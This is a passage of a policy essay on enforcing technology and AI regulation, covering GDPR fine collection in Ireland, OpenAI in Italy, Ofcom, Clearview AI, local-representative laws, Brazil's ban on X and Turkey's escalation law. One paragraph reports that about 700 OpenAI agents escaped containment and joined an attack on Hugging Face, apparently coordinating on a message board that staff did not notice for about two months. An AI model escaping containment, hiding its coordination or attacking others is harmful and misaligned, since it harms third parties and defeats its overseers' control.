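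The New York State Comptroller (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, then audited the city's enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of those might not have held up, but that can't explain the whole gap. Both teams applied the same law to largely the same public evidence, so the reviewers' skill and effort made a large difference even for a duty to publish something. The ordering of duties alone would suggest a smaller difference.

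### Can outsiders do the checking?

A regulator with few staff can use outside experts. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, with the same legal access it has. It must consider any business ties between the expert and the developer over at least the previous 12 months. This could let 36 people oversee much more than they could alone. An auditor hired by the company is in a weaker position, because the company chooses what to show and whether to rehire the auditor. Local Law 144 requires the auditor to be independent, but the employer still pays for the audit.

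Outside investigators without legal powers depend on the company's cooperation. The evaluation organisation METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration" (August 2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Regulators need this kind of detail, but it came from OpenAI's records, and another company could refuse to share its own. Public databases are also limited to what has already been disclosed. Every regulator can read the OECD incident monitor's entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), but it contains only information that was already public.

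Whistleblowers can reveal what a company knows and hides. According to 高 and Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for them, a complaint form for the public and another for companies that build on someone else's model. For risk assessments, whistleblowers may be the best substitute for inspectors, since an employee knows whether the company did the tests it describes. But whistleblowers can't report what nobody inside has noticed, and OpenAI's staff apparently didn't notice the message board for about two months.

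Complaints work best when people know something has happened to them. A downstream company knows whether it received the documentation it needs, and Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in. A rejected job applicant usually doesn't know that a program was involved. New York's department relied on complaints and had received only two about hiring tools, according to the Comptroller. When the auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, staff misrouted about three-quarters of the calls.

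Shared testing could do more to even out differences between countries. If one well-equipped body tests a model, 27 national authorities can use the result without needing their own specialists in model evaluation. The EU has partly done this by leaving general-purpose models to the AI Office. Shared testing works less well for products built on those models, because a model that passes every test can still do harm in a hospital that uses it badly, and only a local authority is likely to visit the hospital. Sharing also requires records that different authorities can read and trust. Sharma and colleagues found that companies' evidence of compliance is rarely in a form that software can check or that can be reused in another country, and they propose a standard format for it.

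None of these helpers can issue an order or a fine. The students published their count of missing audits in 2024, at no cost to the city. Nearly two years later, the Comptroller's audit found that the department still mostly waited for complaints.

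## When does the threat of a fine work?

New York City's reviewers missed most of the potential breaches in the material they reviewed. Even when a regulator finds a breach, the company may never pay a meaningful fine. The authority may never reach a decision, sometimes because of trade pressure from the company's home government. It may choose a fine that is small compared with the profit from the breach, or take so many years that the fine hardly matters. A court may annul the fine, or the company may not pay it. Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition firm, has left several European fines unpaid.

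The earlier formula included most of this in *s*, the chance that the authority imposes a penalty that survives appeal. It left out time, which matters a great deal in the largest European cases.

### Ireland's €4 billion

Many of the biggest technology companies have their main EU establishment in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads the GDPR cases against them. Over six years it imposed €4.04 billion in fines, and by January 2026 it had collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* gave the yearly figures, which the commission released under freedom of information law.

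| Year of fine | Imposed | Collected by January 2026 | Share collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 | 9.6% |
| 2021 | €225m | €800,000 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | Just over €1bn | €17m | 1.7% |
| 2023 | €1.55bn | €815,000 | 0.05% |
| 2024 | €652m | €582,500 | 0.09% |
| 2025 | More than €530m | €125,000 | 0.02% |

Without the €17 million from 2022, the commission collected about €2.4 million in total. That €17 million matches a fine it imposed on Meta in March 2022, so a large company may sometimes pay without a long fight.

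European totals count fines when authorities impose them. DLA Piper put the total at €7.1 billion between May 2018 and January 2026, including about €1.2 billion in the latest year. Its *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2025) gave the same annual figure for 2024. Ireland imposed roughly half of the total in each of those two years and eight of the ten largest GDPR fines ever. The €4.02 billion outstanding in Ireland is 57% of all GDPR fines in Europe, so governments had not collected most of the total.

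Irish law bars the commission from collecting a fine until a court confirms it, and if the company appeals, the commission has to wait for the outcome. The commission said that most of the unpaid fines were under appeal, that it considered none of them uncollectable, and that many of them depended on a case about WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta.

More than four years after Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021, the courts had not decided whether the fine was right. Before Ireland issued the fine, the European Data Protection Board, which settles disputes between national authorities, had told it to reconsider the amount. WhatsApp challenged the board's decision in the EU's General Court, which ruled in December 2022 that the company could challenge only the final Irish decision, in a national court. In February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) ruled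 that WhatsApp could challenge the board's decision after all.

LinkedIn's case has moved just as slowly. The commission fined the company €310 million in October 2024, and two years later Ireland's Supreme Court was preparing to hear an appeal on preliminary issues (The Irish Times, *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge*, 2026). By September 2026 the commission had imposed fines totalling about €4.5 billion, and companies had paid barely €20 million (The Irish Times, *Why it may take years for Google to pay*, 2026).

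Other countries have long delays too. Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, and its Administrative Court did not dismiss the company's appeal until March 2025. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, fined TikTok £12.7 million in April 2023 over its handling of data from children under 13 between 2018 and 2020. TikTok argued that it processed the data for artistic purposes, so the regulator should have got a court's permission first. The lower tribunal considered this as a preliminary issue and rejected the argument in June 2025. The Upper Tribunal rejected TikTok's appeal in *TikTok -v- Information Commissioner* (2026), but called the delay "unfortunate" and advised caution about deciding preliminary issues separately. The case then went back to the lower tribunal, which has yet to decide TikTok's other objections, so the fine is still not final six years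 after the conduct ended.

### Postponed or avoided?

Companies may have learned from the Irish record that they can save money by putting off a fine for years. A company that earns 8% a year on its capital needs only about €63 million today to cover a €100 million fine in six years' time, and about €43 million if it pays in eleven. An eleven-year delay is plausible. Google's €403 million fine in September 2026, over its use of location data, followed complaints that went back to 2018 (The Irish Times, *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs*, 2026), and Google challenged it in November (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026). Rivals can see that a company can delay paying and may go on profiting from the practice in the meantime.

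The other reading is that companies that appeal are using their right to a court's view, not refusing to pay. If many cases are waiting for the WhatsApp ruling, the individual companies are not to blame for the delay. Accounting rules also generally require a company to set money aside once it thinks it will probably have to pay, so the fine reduces its reported profit long before the company pays. A company that expects to win on appeal does not usually have to make this deduction.

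Companies may also appeal for reasons other than the fine, since a finding that stands presumably helps people who sue them for damages. Tinder went to court over a fine of only €11 million about a month after the decision (*Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court*, The Irish Times, 2026), possibly for this reason. But its challenge would make just as much sense as a cheap way to postpone paying.

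On this second reading, the orders that accompany fines matter more than the fines. In 2023 the commission fined Meta €1.2 billion and gave it five months to suspend transfers of Europeans' data to the United States. In 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million and gave it six months to make its data transfers to China comply with the GDPR or suspend them. An order like this costs the company from the day it takes effect, and the company can't delay that cost by setting money aside.

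Orders can also stall, which weakens this argument. In June 2026 the commission was reconsidering the ban on TikTok's data transfers after a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026). The Irish cases also provide little evidence of what firms changed because of a fine. Google had changed how it processes user data in several ways before it was fined, possibly in response to the investigation, other regulators or its own commercial needs.

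### OpenAI in Italy

Italy offers a closer comparison because one authority used both an order and a fine against OpenAI under the same law. On 30 March 2023, after reports of a data breach at ChatGPT, the Italian data protection authority temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI supplied information and offered to cooperate. Twelve days after imposing the ban, the authority suspended it and ordered OpenAI to take several measures, including running a campaign in the Italian media to tell people how ChatGPT used their data.

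The authority later alleged that OpenAI never ran the campaign. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million for this and other alleged breaches, including training its models without first identifying a legal basis and failing to check users' ages. It also ordered a new six-month campaign. OpenAI's court challenge automatically suspended the campaign order. In March 2026 Rome's court of first instance annulled the whole decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

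The Rome court decided that the case against OpenAI belonged to Ireland under the GDPR's one-stop shop, without considering whether the company had broken the law. It did so because the Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment in February 2024, three weeks after Italy opened formal proceedings and almost nine months before it fined the company. The Italian authority had sent Ireland the files on continuing violations and kept those on violations it considered complete. The court found no legal basis for this distinction and held that a pending case moves with the company until an authority takes its final decision. OpenAI set up the subsidiary six days before the 2023 ban, so it can hardly have been trying to escape the Italian case, but another company could now set one up for that purpose.

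A higher court could still disagree, but according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the outcome is in practice as bad for the authority as losing on the merits. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled order as the only final GDPR enforcement action on generative AI by any European authority. So although the GDPR's maximum fines have been in force for eight years, no fine against a chatbot developer has survived in court.

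OpenAI cooperated within twelve days of the ban but litigated the fine for 16 months without paying it. This is decent evidence that orders get companies to act faster than fines do, although it is a single case and OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate in 2023, when regulators across Europe were deciding how to handle a four-month-old product. The pressure also seems to have ended when the ban was lifted, if the authority was right that OpenAI never ran the campaign.

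Italy also handled the appeal differently from Ireland. In March 2025 the Rome court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full €15 million. OpenAI could still appeal, but the authority could have collected at once if OpenAI had lost. Ireland and Italy apply the same GDPR, but national procedure determines what security a company must provide while it appeals.

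### Adult sites in Britain

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, has fined companies more quickly. Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required pornography sites to check that users are adults. Ofcom's cases show whether sites changed their practices as well as whether they paid their fines.

On 4 September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined one provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for not answering a request for information. The site has added age checks, and its breach, which began in July 2025, ended that November, at least nine months before the fine. Ofcom fined another provider, Youngtek, £600,000 in May 2026 for a breach that ended in September 2025. These firms seem to have responded to the rule or the investigation, and to the possible consequences of continuing.

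In April 2026 Hoddinott and Storey, in *Adult sites brazenly 'ignore' Ofcom fines*, reported that Ofcom had received £55,000 of about £3 million in fines. All of it came from Itai Tech, the company behind a site that made fake nude images. Itai Tech also blocked British users. AVS Group, which owed £1.05 million, added age checks but did not pay. Two of the other fines were not due yet, and two were interim penalties in wider investigations. By the end of June, Ofcom had fined nine companies a total of £6.1 million, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2026). All nine were based abroad or did not say where they were based. Ofcom refused to say how much they had paid.

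AVS may have had a good reason to add age checks but not pay its fine. According to Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026), the regulator can ask a court to block a site that keeps breaking the rules, but not one that has only failed to pay. The checks removed the grounds for a block and left Ofcom to pursue a debt. Ofcom usually has less trouble collecting fines from companies with assets in Britain. Its *Section 400 Accounts 2025-2026* record £47.2 million in penalties across all the industries it regulates and £47.1 million received, though some of the money may relate to earlier years.

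Ofcom said in late 2025 that more than half of the 100 most popular adult services in the UK had introduced age checks since July, according to a news story on Newswav. The law firm Slaughter and May counted an £800,000 fine in early 2026 as the fifth under the Act, so Ofcom had apparently issued no more than four by late 2025. Most of those services therefore changed before they could have learned much from a rival's fine, and long before they could know whether Ofcom would collect.

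The British cases are evidence that a rule can work even when fines go unpaid, but they give little support to the idea that the fines made companies comply. The simplest explanation is that firms look ahead. A fine for something a company has already stopped doing gives it no reason to change, so it may contest the fine or ignore it. Companies change their conduct when they face a larger fine or a block for continuing. This threat may work less well against Google or Meta, because using personal data is central to their business and they can afford to litigate for a decade. Age checks lose a site some visitors, and a small site that can't afford the loss can withdraw from the country.

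### Why a high maximum says little

The EU's AI Act has three levels of maximum fine, while other AI laws set fixed sums.

| Law and breach | Maximum fine | Maximum for a firm with €10bn turnover |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | €35m or 7% of worldwide turnover | €700m |
| EU AI Act, most other duties | €15m or 3% | €300m |
| EU AI Act, misleading information to authorities | €7.5m or 1% | €100m |
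| California SB 53 | $1m per violation | $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations | The same |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 30m won (about $20,000) | The same |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an EU authority would fine this company €30 million, a tenth of the maximum. The authority has a 20% chance of detecting the breach and a 50% chance of imposing a fine that survives appeal, and the company would pay after six years. With the same 8% return as before, the expected penalty in today's money is €30 million × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.63, or about €1.9 million. Suppose also that California has an 80% chance of detecting a single violation and a 90% chance of imposing a $1 million fine that survives appeal, and would collect it after a year. The expected penalty there is about $0.7 million. The European maximum is more than 300 times the California fine, but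 the expected penalty is only about three times as large.

Even a tenth of the maximum may be too high an estimate. The Online Safety Act allows fines of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's fines on those nine companies averaged less than £0.7 million each, under 4% of £18 million. Fines of that size may be proportionate for small firms, but a manager who reads only the statute will overestimate the risk.

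A low maximum fine is more informative than a high one because it limits the expected penalty however good the regulator is. If a duty costs €4 million to meet, it isn't worth meeting just to avoid South Korea's maximum fine of $20,000, however often the regulator inspects, so the country has to rely on other pressures such as reputation or corrective orders. Its government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year after the law took effect in January 2026, which made the expected penalty for that year zero.

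How long an AI Act fine takes to collect will depend on who imposes it. If a national authority imposes it, national courts and procedures will determine whether the company has to pay while it appeals, so the differences between Ireland and Italy could reappear. The Commission itself fines developers of general-purpose models, and challenging its decisions in the EU's courts does not automatically suspend them. A developer that wants to delay payment until the judgment normally has to provide a financial guarantee, much as OpenAI did in Italy.

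## What changes when a firm has a presence in the country?

Clearview AI, the facial-recognition company with the unpaid European fines, is based in New York. It collects photographs of faces from the internet, converts each one into a set of numbers, and sells searches of the database, mainly to police forces. It appears to have no office, assets or representative in the EU, so its record is a good test of how well a rule works against a firm that the regulator cannot reach.

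### A firm with nothing in Europe

Regulators in six European countries have found that Clearview broke data protection law. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* lists five of the decisions, and PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* adds the Dutch one.

| Country | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Early 2022 | €20m |
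| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.55m |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20m |
| France | October 2022 | €20m |
| France | May 2023 | €5.2m more, for ignoring the order to stop |
| Austria | May 2023 | None |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5m, plus up to about €5m if the breach continued |

Clearview's EU fines come to €95.7 million, or about €100 million with the extra Dutch penalty. In April 2025, *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon with Italy's IrpiMedia, found that the company had paid none of this and seemed not to have deleted Europeans' data.

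Many authorities could act against Clearview because it has no main establishment in the EU, so the one-stop shop gives it no lead authority. A company with a Dublin subsidiary usually deals with one regulator that can reach its bank accounts. Clearview has to deal with every authority, but none of them can reach its accounts.

The Greek authority could not deliver its decision to Clearview. It sent the papers through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, but nobody from the company came to receive them. Italy tried the same route and got no reply, and its state lawyers recommended hiring an American law firm. A spokesperson for the Greek authority told Solomon that it could not start collecting the fine because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe. The €20 million fine was the maximum and the authority's largest on a private company. Two officials said the authority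 chose the amount for its symbolic weight and did not expect to collect it.

Clearview argues that the GDPR doesn't apply to it because it has no place of business and no customers in the EU. It lacks customers there partly because regulators penalise organisations that use it. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) for using Clearview, and the Dutch authority has warned organisations in the Netherlands to expect heavy fines if they do the same. Regulators can fine local customers even when the supplier has no presence in the country. This approach probably keeps European police from searching the database, but Europeans' faces remain in it, and police elsewhere can still search them.

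### Four years on whether the law applies

Clearview ignored the EU authorities but appealed the British regulator's decision. The Information Commissioner had fined it and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal overturned both the fine and the order. It accepted that UK law can apply to a foreign company whose work relates to monitoring people in Britain, but held that Clearview's services to foreign police and security agencies fell outside the law.

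The Upper Tribunal reversed that result on 6 October 2025. In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), three judges decided that the exclusion for state activities does not extend to a private company just because its clients are governments. They also held that software can monitor behaviour without a person watching, and that the law covers a company whose processing relates to monitoring by someone else. The ICO won on three of its four grounds, according to its statement *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview then got permission to appeal.

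The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the three questions before the court as described to it by Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the regulator. If Clearview itself monitors people in the UK, it loses. If only its clients do, the judges must decide whether its processing relates to their monitoring, and then whether working for foreign states exempts it. No judgment had appeared by early December 2026.

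Even if the Commissioner won, the First-tier Tribunal would still have to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was right, more than four years after it was imposed. Only then would the Commissioner face the problem that the Greek regulator already has.

Clearview may spend so much on fighting a fine it can ignore because an order to delete data worries it more than the money. It argues that having to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). Its former chief executive has said that nobody can tell from a photo whether someone is French, so the company cannot delete only French people's data. If that is true, obeying any one country could mean deleting a large part of the database. However, Solomon notes that Clearview told the Hamburg authority it had deleted certain data.

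### Why a fine stops at the border

The European Data Protection Board commissioned *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR* (Kastlová, 2024) after the Dutch authority asked how to collect a fine from another company outside the EU. The report first explains that, under international law, states have a lot of freedom to make rules about conduct abroad. But they may not enforce those rules there without the other state's consent, as an international court held in 1927 in a dispute between France and Turkey over a collision at sea.

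The limit affects detection as well as collection. A European official can't inspect a server in New York or question staff there without US consent. The Federal Trade Commission, the main American privacy enforcer, has agreements with the Dutch and Irish authorities, but they are voluntary and cover only conduct that both countries prohibit. A firm's absence therefore lowers both *p* and *s* in the earlier formula.

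American courts are willing to enforce foreign judgments between private parties, but they do not collect foreign taxes or fines. By Kastlová's count, 38 states have adopted one of two model laws with that exclusion, and the rest do much the same through case law. Courts look at whether the payment compensates somebody or punishes an offence against the public, whatever the foreign law calls it. The leading modern case began when a French court ordered Yahoo to stop French users reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia, with penalties for each day of delay. In 2006, a US appeals court said it was "exceedingly unlikely" that any American court would enforce such a penalty.

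Britain has a rule similar to the American one. A fine under the AI Act would presumably be as hard to enforce in the United States as one under the GDPR, since both are meant to punish. Yet the AI Act covers developers abroad that sell into the EU, and even some that don't sell there but whose systems' output is used there.

Kastlová found that an Arizona court once recognised a Canadian judgment for nearly $500,000 in investigation costs, because it reimbursed the regulator and did not punish anyone. She therefore suggests that authorities send complainants to court for compensation, which the complainants could then try to recover in the United States. That might work for a large group with a well-funded lawyer, but a single person whose face is in a database has little to gain from a transatlantic lawsuit.

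Clearview's behaviour in the United States suggests that its compliance depends more on whether a court can reach it than on its attitude to privacy. In 2022 it settled a suit that the American Civil Liberties Union had brought under Illinois's biometric privacy law. It agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States and, for five years, to any customer in Illinois, including the police. In 2025 a federal judge approved a separate settlement that gave the people in the database a 23% stake in the company. Clearview agreed to these settlements at home, yet it would not collect its post from a consulate. The comparison with Greece is loose because the American cases were private suits under a different law.

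A regulator can collect the fine or the value of the firm's reachable assets, whichever is smaller. If *A* is the value of those assets, the expected penalty becomes *p* × *s* × min(*F*, *A*). In country A from the earlier example, where the duty costs €4 million to meet, a company with €15 million in reachable assets faces an expected penalty of €6 million and complies. A company with €5 million faces an expected penalty of only €2 million, so it doesn't comply. A firm needs at least €10 million in reachable assets there to make compliance worthwhile. Clearview has no reachable assets, so its expected penalty is zero however large the fine.

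This treats *A* as fixed, but a firm that wants to grow in a country, or has executives who want to visit it, has more to lose than its current bank balance. A newer tactic targets the executives. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb asked prosecutors to act against Clearview and its managers under a section of Austria's data protection law that makes some breaches criminal. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that executives could face jail. A complaint is only a request to investigate, although PPC Land's headline calls it a charge. The Dutch authority has also looked into whether it can hold the directors personally liable.

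### Rules that make a firm appoint someone

Many legislatures have tried to prevent the problem by requiring foreign firms to have someone in the country before they do business there. These requirements sound alike but differ a lot in what they let authorities act against.

| Rule | Who must appoint | What the appointee answers for | If the firm appoints nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 27 | Firms outside the EU that sell to or monitor people in it, unless the processing is occasional and low-risk | Its own records and its answers to the authority | Fine of up to €10m or 2% of turnover |
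| AI Act, Article 22 | Foreign providers of high-risk systems | Its own tasks, with fines of up to €15m or 3% | Order to appoint one, then restriction or withdrawal of the product |
| AI Act, Article 54 | Foreign developers of general-purpose models, except most open-source ones | Its own tasks | Fine on the developer of up to €15m or 3% |
| Digital Services Act, Article 13 | Foreign online services, such as platforms and hosts, offered in the EU | The service's breaches too | Fine of up to 6% of turnover; any member state can act |
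| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Foreign AI firms above a size threshold | The firm answers for the agent's breaches | Fine of up to 30m won (about $20,000) |
| India, IT Rules 2021 | Social media platforms with at least 5m registered users | The platform's failures of due diligence, personally | Loss of immunity for users' posts |

The GDPR's representative is mainly a point of contact. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Fin(d)ing Dutch DPA imposes €525,000 fine* explains that authorities and members of the public can deal with the representative instead of the firm. For a while it was unclear whether authorities could also fine the representative for what the firm did. According to Mondaq's *EDPB adopts final version of guidelines on the territorial scope*, the European Data Protection Board changed its wording so that authorities can "initiate enforcement through a representative", which is liable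 only for its own duties. In 2021, the High Court in London also refused to let a claimant sue a representative for the foreign company's breaches.

Few people would take the job of representative if it meant paying Clearview's fines, and Mondaq expects the narrower liability to bring more providers into the market. But a representative with this narrower liability only ensures that somebody opens the letter, which was the problem the Greek consulate had. The arrangement doesn't help collect the fines.

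The duty to appoint a representative is also hard to enforce, because a firm that breaks it may have nobody in the country for the authority to punish. The Dutch authority fined Locatefamily.com, a website that published people's contact details, €525,000 for having no representative. It added €20,000 for every two weeks of delay, up to €120,000, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Locatefamily.com fined EUR 525,000 for failure to appoint an EU representative* (2021). More than two years later, the authority wanted help collecting the fine. It had more success under the previous law with WhatsApp, which had millions of European users to keep and set up an Irish establishment before the authority finalised its penalty.

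The AI Act requires the representative for a high-risk system to check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and to keep it available to the authorities for ten years. The representative for a general-purpose model does the same for the AI Office. This moves some of the developer's evidence into the EU. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must resign and tell the authorities why. A representative whose income depends on the provider may be slow to do so, though one for a high-risk system can be fined for neglecting its tasks.

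The requirement for non-EU providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU starts in December 2027, along with the other high-risk duties. Importers must check that the provider has appointed one, so an authority that can't reach a developer in Shenzhen can act against the importer in Hamburg. The EU's new directive on defective products, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, goes further by letting injured people claim compensation from the importer or the authorised representative when the manufacturer is outside the EU.

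The Digital Services Act makes the representative liable for the platform's breaches and requires the platform to give it enough power and money to cooperate. German officials failed to deliver papers to the messaging service Telegram in Dubai, and in 2022 Germany fined it €5.1 million, partly because it had not named anyone in Germany to receive legal documents. Telegram has since appointed a representative in Belgium under the Digital Services Act, but that representative is a small service company, and a fine of 6% of Telegram's turnover would bankrupt it long before the regulator collected the full amount.

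South Korea does the reverse and holds the foreign firm responsible if its agent breaks the rules. Foreign firms must appoint an agent if they have revenue of at least 1 trillion won, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won or a million daily users in Korea. The low fine for having no agent is unlikely to influence firms that large. Under Korea's data protection law, some foreign companies appointed outside agents with no real role in the business, so since October 2025 that law has required a foreign company with a Korean subsidiary to use the subsidiary as its agent.

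India requires large platforms to have three staff who live in the country: a chief compliance officer, a 24-hour contact for the police, and a complaints officer. The chief compliance officer must be a senior employee and can be held personally liable. Twitter missed the May 2021 deadline for these appointments, and the government told the Delhi High Court that the company had lost its immunity for what its users posted. By August, the government accepted that Twitter had appointed permanent staff. Since February 2026, the same rules have required large platforms to have AI-generated content labelled, so the compliance officer is now responsible for that too.

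### Brazil and X

In Brazil, a court dealt with X, a company that had a local presence and gave it up. The dispute began in April 2024, when X's owner, Elon Musk, said the platform would restore accounts that Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes had ordered it to block. Musk called the orders censorship. Moraes, who was investigating supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro over disinformation and attacks on democratic institutions, opened an inquiry into Musk and threatened daily fines.

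In August, X failed to block more accounts as ordered. Moraes threatened to arrest its legal representative in Brazil if the company did not comply within 24 hours. On 17 August, X announced that it was closing its Brazilian office to protect its staff. Brazilians could still use the service, but the court no longer had a company representative in the country to summon.

Brazil's civil code requires a foreign company authorised to operate there to have a permanent representative with the power to receive court papers. On 28 August Moraes posted on X that the company had 24 hours to name one. When it did not, he suspended the platform across Brazil on 30 August and set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day for anyone who used a virtual private network to get around the ban. Three days later, a panel of five justices, including Moraes, unanimously upheld the suspension.

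X had little money in Brazil, so Moraes also froze the accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Musk's company SpaceX. He treated the two as one economic group, although they have different shareholders. Starlink had around 250,000 customers in Brazil. It first refused to block X unless it got its money back, but agreed to do so on 3 September. On 13 September Moraes transferred 18.35 million reais (about $3.3 million) to the treasury to cover X's fines. About 11 million reais came from Starlink and 7.3 million from X.

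On 18 September X became available again to many Brazilians after it changed the network service that carried its traffic. X said the restored access was inadvertent. Moraes imposed a further fine of 5 million reais a day. Two days later X reappointed the lawyer who had been its representative in August. It also blocked the accounts and paid the remaining fines, which brought the total to 28.6 million reais (about $5.2 million). X had paid into the wrong bank, which delayed the end of the ban until 8 October, 39 days after Moraes had imposed it.

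X more likely complied because it had lost some 20 million users, many of whom were opening accounts on rival platforms, and perhaps also because of the risk to Starlink. The seized money is a less likely reason, since the total was small for a company of X's size and gave X no further reason to obey once it was gone. Appointing a representative was one of the conditions X accepted to end the ban, not its reason for accepting them.

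Rumble, a video platform popular with the American right, refused to appoint a representative. Moraes suspended it for this in February 2025, and it sued him in Florida. It had only just returned to Brazil after leaving in 2023, so it had much less to lose. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that every internet platform operating in Brazil must have an office there and a representative with the power to comply with orders and pay fines.

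### Turkey's steps

Turkey's parliament wrote this kind of escalation into law in July 2020. Foreign social networks with more than a million daily visits from Turkey must appoint a representative, and those that do not face sanctions that increase on a published timetable.

| Stage | Sanction |
|---|---|
| Notice | 30 days to appoint a representative |
| First fine | 10m lira (about $1.2m in late 2020) |
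| 30 days later | 30m lira |
| 30 days later | Turkish taxpayers may not buy new advertising on the platform |
| Three months later | A court can cut its bandwidth by 50% |
| 30 days later | A court can cut it by up to 90% |

A platform that appoints a representative pays only a quarter of the fines and recovers its advertising and bandwidth.

In November 2020 the regulator fined Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Periscope, YouTube and TikTok. None of them had appointed a representative by the December deadline for the second fine. A few days after that fine, YouTube announced that it would appoint one. TikTok and Facebook followed in January 2021. Facebook did so one day before the regulator banned advertising on Twitter, Periscope and Pinterest. Twitter held out until March, about a month before a court could have slowed its service, and no court had to order a slowdown.

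The platforms mostly ignored the fines, and gave in shortly before or after they lost advertising revenue. The adult sites that Ofcom fined behaved in much the same way. The advertising ban is the cleverest step because the authorities do not need to find any of the platform's assets. They only forbid Turkish businesses to pay it, much as the Dutch authority warned Clearview's potential customers. The ban would have no effect on a firm like Clearview, which has no Turkish revenue to lose.

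Turkey tightened the law in October 2022. A little over two years earlier, platforms only had to name a contact. Now an individual representative must be a Turkish citizen living in Turkey. Platforms with more than 10 million daily visits need a representative with full technical, legal and financial responsibility, and if that representative is a company, it must be a subsidiary the platform has set up.

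### How many firms have a representative

Nobody knows what share of the firms covered by the GDPR's Article 27 have appointed a representative. Firms must name their representative in their privacy notices but do not have to register one with any authority. Researchers could count the representatives named in those notices, but they would first need a list of foreign firms that sell to or monitor people in the EU, and no such list exists. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019) explain how to tell whether a firm is covered but do not list the firms. A study of websites could cover those that quote prices in euros, for example, but it would miss a company like Clearview, whose European data subjects may never have heard of it.

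Compliance with a duty to appoint a local representative can be counted only where the law covers a few large firms. All the big platforms that Turkey fined in 2020 had agreed to appoint one by the following spring. In South Korea, OpenAI and Google were the foreign companies known to meet the threshold for the duty when the AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. High compliance among firms like these reveals little about the rest, because they already had local customers, advertisers or offices and wanted a presence in the country anyway.

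### Are local staff hostages?

Critics call some of these duties "hostage-taking laws". They argue that a government with a named employee in its jurisdiction does not need a fine, an appeal or a court. It can threaten the employee, and the company will probably give in to demands it would have fought in court, such as demands to remove criticism of the government.

There is good evidence that governments put pressure on firms through their local staff. In September 2021, as voting began in Russia's parliamentary election, Apple and Google removed an app made by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russian officials had threatened to prosecute named local employees, and according to later press reports agents had gone to the home of Google's most senior executive in Moscow. In May 2021 police visited Twitter's offices in Delhi after it had labelled a ruling-party politician's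 post as manipulated. Brazil is a democracy with independent courts, but its police detained the head of Google's Brazilian business in 2012 over videos the company had not removed, and a Facebook vice-president in 2016 over WhatsApp messages that he had no way to hand over.

Most of these people were not there because the law required it. Google had staff in Moscow because it sold advertising in Russia, and Russia's law requiring large foreign platforms to open an office took effect only in 2022. But a company that fears for its staff can normally withdraw them, and a law that requires a local representative means it can do so only if it is willing to lose the market too. X closed its office in Brazil and was then blocked there for not having a legal representative.

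A second reply is that governments can censor without a local representative to threaten. Just before Turkey's election in May 2023, Twitter restricted some accounts there, and Musk said Turkey would otherwise have slowed down the whole service. This is a fair point about large platforms, but it also implies that a representative adds little to a government's power over firms that want to stay, which weakens the case for requiring one.

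The effect of requiring a local representative depends partly on how the duty is written. Under the EU's laws, the representative can be a company, which authorities can fine, but they have no ground to jail anyone for what the foreign firm published. India's rules single out an individual, as do Turkey's when the representative is a person. When Turkey's government defended its law in 2020, it pointed to Germany, which already required social networks to name someone to receive legal documents. The two duties looked alike on paper, but the German one gave courts an address, while the Turkish one gave officials leverage over a platform's content in a country where courts rarely refuse removal requests.

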